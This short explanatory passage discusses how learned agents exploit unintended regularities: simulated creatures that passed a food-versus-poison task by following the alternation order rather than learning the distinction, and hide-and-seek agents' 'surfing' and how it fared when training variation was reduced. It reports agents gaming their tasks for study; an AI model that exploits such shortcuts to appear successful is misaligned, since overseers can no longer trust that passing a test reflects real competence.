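Even very reliable behaviour can depend on something nobody has thought to vary. In one story collected by Lehman and colleagues, simulated creatures had to learn by experience which objects were food and which were poison. They did so well that they seemed to have learned this, but their networks ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a creature only had to do the opposite of whatever had just been right. The researchers discovered this by examining the networks, and then randomised the order.

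Surfing has been tested more strictly than that, because the number of boxes, their shapes and the layout of the walls all varied during training. When the researchers removed the walls and reduced the variation, the agents went through only two or four of the six stages and never surfed. But the agents had practised on these variations. Anyone who understands why surfing works would expect it to work on other things that a seeker can both stand on and grab, such as an unlocked ramp. The researchers did not report whether a seeker ever tried this.
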